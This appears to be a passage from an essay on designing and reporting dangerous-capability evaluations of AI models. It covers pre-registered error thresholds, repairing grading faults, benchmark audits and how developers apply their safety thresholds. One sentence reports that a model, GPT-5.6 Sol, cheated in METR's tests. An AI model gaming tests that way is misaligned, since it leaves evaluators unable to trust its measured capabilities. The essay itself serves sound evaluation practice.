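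NIST does not appear to have published a final version by late November. The NAAIMES guide, from July, cites the draft. NIST's evaluation centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November the centre released another initial draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do.

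NAAIMES gives the most specific advice on dividing the data, suggesting percentages for tuning and for the final measurement. Carro and colleagues suggest only that evaluators specify in advance which tests will track progress and which they will save for the finished model. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a broader requirement, that evaluations demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Splitting a single set of tasks can't establish external validity, which means that results under test conditions carry over to the real world.

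The guides leave others to decide how much error is acceptable. *PREP-Eval* tells evaluators to set and justify the amount. NAAIMES recommends calculating how many items a test needs for adequate statistical power, but puts the interpretation of results outside its scope. The EU Code asks developers to define measurable risk tiers and allow a safety margin, but lets them choose both. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, highlights NIST's advice to document what an evaluation will measure and how people will use the results. This documentation is a necessary first step towards setting a threshold, but a team could complete it without setting one.

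Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before entering service, with different targets for different consequences. It proposes that similar thresholds inform decisions about deploying AI. It also asks evaluators to report how much each task's result varies between runs.

That variation can matter a great deal for a dangerous capability. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its first attempts at 160 tasks. If it solves the same 16 tasks every time, an attacker who tries each task ten times still solves only 16. If it has an independent 10% chance on every attempt at every task, the attacker will solve about 65% of the tasks, or 104. A reader who is given only the 10% average can't tell which case applies.

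According to the Princeton University researchers, the NIST draft recommends that evaluators consider results for each item as well as the total when reporting, and qualify their claims appropriately. The draft treats publishing transcripts as an emerging practice. Under NAAIMES, evaluators should record the settings they discarded and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. Those labels would also help an outsider check whether a team kept to its budget of test runs.

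### When a model outgrows the plan

Critics can reasonably object that AI models change too fast for a plan written in advance. A token budget that was generous for last year's model may be too small for this year's. A new model may also cheat in a way nobody expected, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, so that the planned scoring rule no longer measures anything useful. Sticking to the plan would then produce a worse evaluation.

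Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators can depart from a plan and explore the data freely, as long as they explain what they changed and show which analyses they had planned. They concede that their protocol is a poor fit for work on very short timelines, purely exploratory studies, and routine evaluations whose methods and decision rules are already standard.

The last exception helps with fast releases. Most of the plan doesn't depend on which model the team is testing, so the team could register a standing version and fill in the model, token budget and dates each time. It would then have to settle only those entries under deadline pressure, instead of a whole design.

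Still, explaining a change doesn't undo its effect on the error rate. A team that switches to a more favourable formula after seeing the score may have a higher chance of false reassurance than the 5% it registered, even if it gives an excellent reason. The team's freedom to make changes should therefore depend on what it knows at the time.

| When the team makes the change | Example | Treatment |
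|---|---|---|
| Before the test opens | The pilot shows that the token budget is too small | Amend the plan, give the new version a date and keep the old one |
| After the test opens, before the team learns any scores | A tool crashes on six tasks | Follow the registered fault rules; the custodian records what happened |
| After the team learns the scores | A reviewer argues that a correlation of 0.3 is too low | Report the planned analysis first and the new one beside it, with the date and reason |

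In the last case, a change that makes the verdict more cautious deserves more leeway than one that clears the model. The error threshold limits how often the team clears a dangerous model, and withholding clearance from a model that passed can't make that error more frequent. It can cause more false alarms, which the developer has to accept or prevent with a better test.

### Repairing faults after the test opens

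Some changes are hard to avoid because the test itself is wrong. A task may omit a requirement that its grading script checks, or the script may accept an answer that doesn't work. NAAIMES tells evaluators to document such problems and judge whether to rerun the affected parts. It recommends reading transcripts, particularly those of failed or anomalous runs.

Reading mainly the failures is an efficient way to find correct answers that the tests rejected, but it will miss most of the wrong answers that the tests accepted, because those count as successes. If evaluators correct only the grading errors they find among the failures, the score can only go up.

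OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which led it to abandon the benchmark, covered 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is enough to make small differences between leading models hard to interpret. But this share can't be extended to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for the models' poor results on them. The audit also can't show how often weak tests accepted wrong solutions on problems that models usually passed. SWE-bench Pro has since needed an audit too.

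A developer making a rule-out claim wants a low score, so the temptation is reversed. Suppose grading scripts mark 23 of the team's 160 attempts as successes, three more than the limit. Four of those 23 answers are wrong, and five of the 137 marked as failures are correct.

| What the team audits | Successes after correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | Not cleared |
| Successes only | 19 | Cleared |
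| Failures only | 28 | Not cleared |
| Both | 24 | Not cleared |

Every correction in the second row is right, and the verdict is still wrong. A fair repair could go like this:

1. Record the fault, the date, who found it and what that person knew about the results.
2. Describe the fault without reference to the model's score, and search all 160 tasks for it.
3. Ask people who don't know which attempts passed to decide which tasks are affected.
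4. Fix and rerun those tasks with the frozen set-up, or drop them if the plan calls for that.
5. Publish the original and corrected results together.

If the correction turns a failure into a pass, the team should confirm the pass on the reserve tasks before clearing the model. If the correction turns a pass into a failure, the developer should act on the failure in the meantime.

Dropping faulty tasks changes what a score means. Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of its problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. A model that had solved 40 of the original 50 would have scored 80%. If it had failed all seven of the dropped problems, its score would rise to 93%, and if it had solved all seven, its score would fall to 77%. Evaluators therefore have to rescore older models on the corrected set before comparing them with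 new ones.

Faulty answer keys can distort some measures more than others. The Princeton University researchers studied how well AI agents predict their own success on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. An agent that solved a task and was confident about it looked overconfident if the answer key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, almost every agent's predictions looked better.

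The analysis program can also have a fault, like the one METR found in its time-horizon fits. The team can treat it the same way, by publishing the original and corrected results and applying the correction to every model.

### How developers apply their own thresholds

The developer's safety framework usually determines what happens next, whatever evaluators register. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all define their dangerous capability levels largely in words. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Definitions like this don't specify which success rate on which tasks would meet them, or the accepted probability of wrongly concluding that a model falls short.

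OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer can respond to a close result. In August 2026, before releasing the model, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at that level and limited access to the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. In February it had also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached the lower level, High, as a precaution. In both cases OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model had reached the level in question, and evaluators should treat a failed rule-out claim the same way.

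Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reached the opposite verdict on a different risk, concluding that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to cause harm, but had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two findings are compatible because helping a capable group takes less capability than enabling a new kind of weapon. But without a numerical cut-off or error rate, an outsider can't calculate how close the model came to the threshold or how likely the judgement is to be wrong.

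A developer can also change what it has promised to do at a threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, reorganised the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer may have good reasons for such a revision, and this one was public and dated, but a fixed error threshold gives little protection if the developer can still change what it will do when the cut-off is crossed.

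Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds a margin by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level, to give warning before a model reaches that level. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level but not the critical level itself. An alert threshold serves some of the same purpose as a confidence bound, because it prompts action while the best estimate is still below the cut-off. But to know how much protection it gives, evaluators would need to know how often a model could go from below the alert threshold to above the critical level between tests.

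Developers have good reasons to rely on judgement. No single test can establish whether a model can do something as broad as running a cyberattack, so they combine benchmarks, expert red-teaming and studies of people using the model. A success rate fixed in a policy could also become meaningless once models find a loophole or the tasks leak. The NIST draft acknowledges that the science of AI measurement is developing rapidly, which is a reason not to write today's numbers into a lasting policy.

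These are good reasons to keep numbers out of the framework, but they don't apply to the plan for one test of one model. At that point the developer knows which tasks it will use and can state a cut-off and an error threshold a few weeks ahead. It can also record its judgement by asking the decision-makers to write down, before the results arrive, which findings would change their minds. An outside reviewer could later compare those notes with the decision.

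### The verdict in the running example

Suppose the team's plan named the simple formula for the corrected bound and a correlation of 0.3 as the governing analysis, and treated the other calculations as information for the reader. The registered rule is met, and the report could read:

> **The verdict is "below 20%".** The plan, registered before the test opened, specified the simple corrected bound with a correlation of 0.3, which gives 19.2%. The margin is small, and the bound would exceed 20% if the correlation were above about 0.44, which the data do not rule out. Two stricter calculations, which the team did not choose in advance, would not have supported the claim.

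Now suppose the plan required an upper bound below 20% but didn't specify how to calculate it. The data are the same, but the team has no registered reason to prefer 19.2% to the higher figures. The report should then read:

> The verdict is **not established**. The plan required an upper bound below 20% but did not specify which formula or correlation to use. The estimated success rate is 10.3%, and reasonable calculations give upper bounds from 19.2% to 20.9%. The result therefore does not establish whether the rate is below 20%.

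Identical data lead to different verdicts here because the 5% limit applies to a procedure, and in the second case the team never fixed one. If the team chooses a calculation after seeing the bounds, it will in effect use whichever one clears the model.

The first verdict also has a weakness, because it relies on a registered assumption that may be false. For a direct count of successes on 160 tasks, a true correlation of 0.5 would raise the chance of false reassurance from 5% to about 7.5%. Under the cost rule, a 7.5% risk is acceptable only if false reassurance is at most about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, but the team's threshold implied that it is 19 times as bad. The developer should see the 7.5% figure before it decides.

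The team could have avoided the problem by registering a stricter rule requiring the claim to hold for every correlation from 0.2 to 0.5. *RankCert* uses a rule of this kind to choose among eight AI tutors. A tutor must meet seven conditions, including staying in first place when the researcher leaves out any one subject area or type of simulated student. If any condition fails, the program gives a fixed message that the evidence is insufficient, and nobody may replace it with a softer recommendation.

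In 1,280 simulated settings, *RankCert* lost less than a method that always picked a tutor, but it did no better than a simpler rule that declined to choose when its confidence was low. When the two rules made a choice about equally often, the average losses from their choices differed by 0.0002 on the study's outcome scale, with a 95% interval from −0.0024 to 0.0032. Much of the benefit may therefore come from being allowed not to choose. The study used simulated students, so it doesn't show how many checks an AI safety test needs. But a team should probably require only those that address a specific doubt, such as the correlation here.

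With a margin this thin, the developer's best option is to get better evidence before release. People could grade all 160 test attempts, which would remove the uncertainty from the grader correction. If they found 16 successes, the claim would hold even with a correlation of 0.5, where the upper bound would be about 16.2%, or 17.9% by Wilson's more cautious method. The team should register the formula, the correlation and the labelling rules before grading starts, and should accept the new result even if it overturns a pass. If the first verdict was "not established", regrading gives the model a second chance to pass, so the new rule should use a stricter error threshold. Until grading is finished, the developer can apply the stricter safeguards, whichever version of the report it received.
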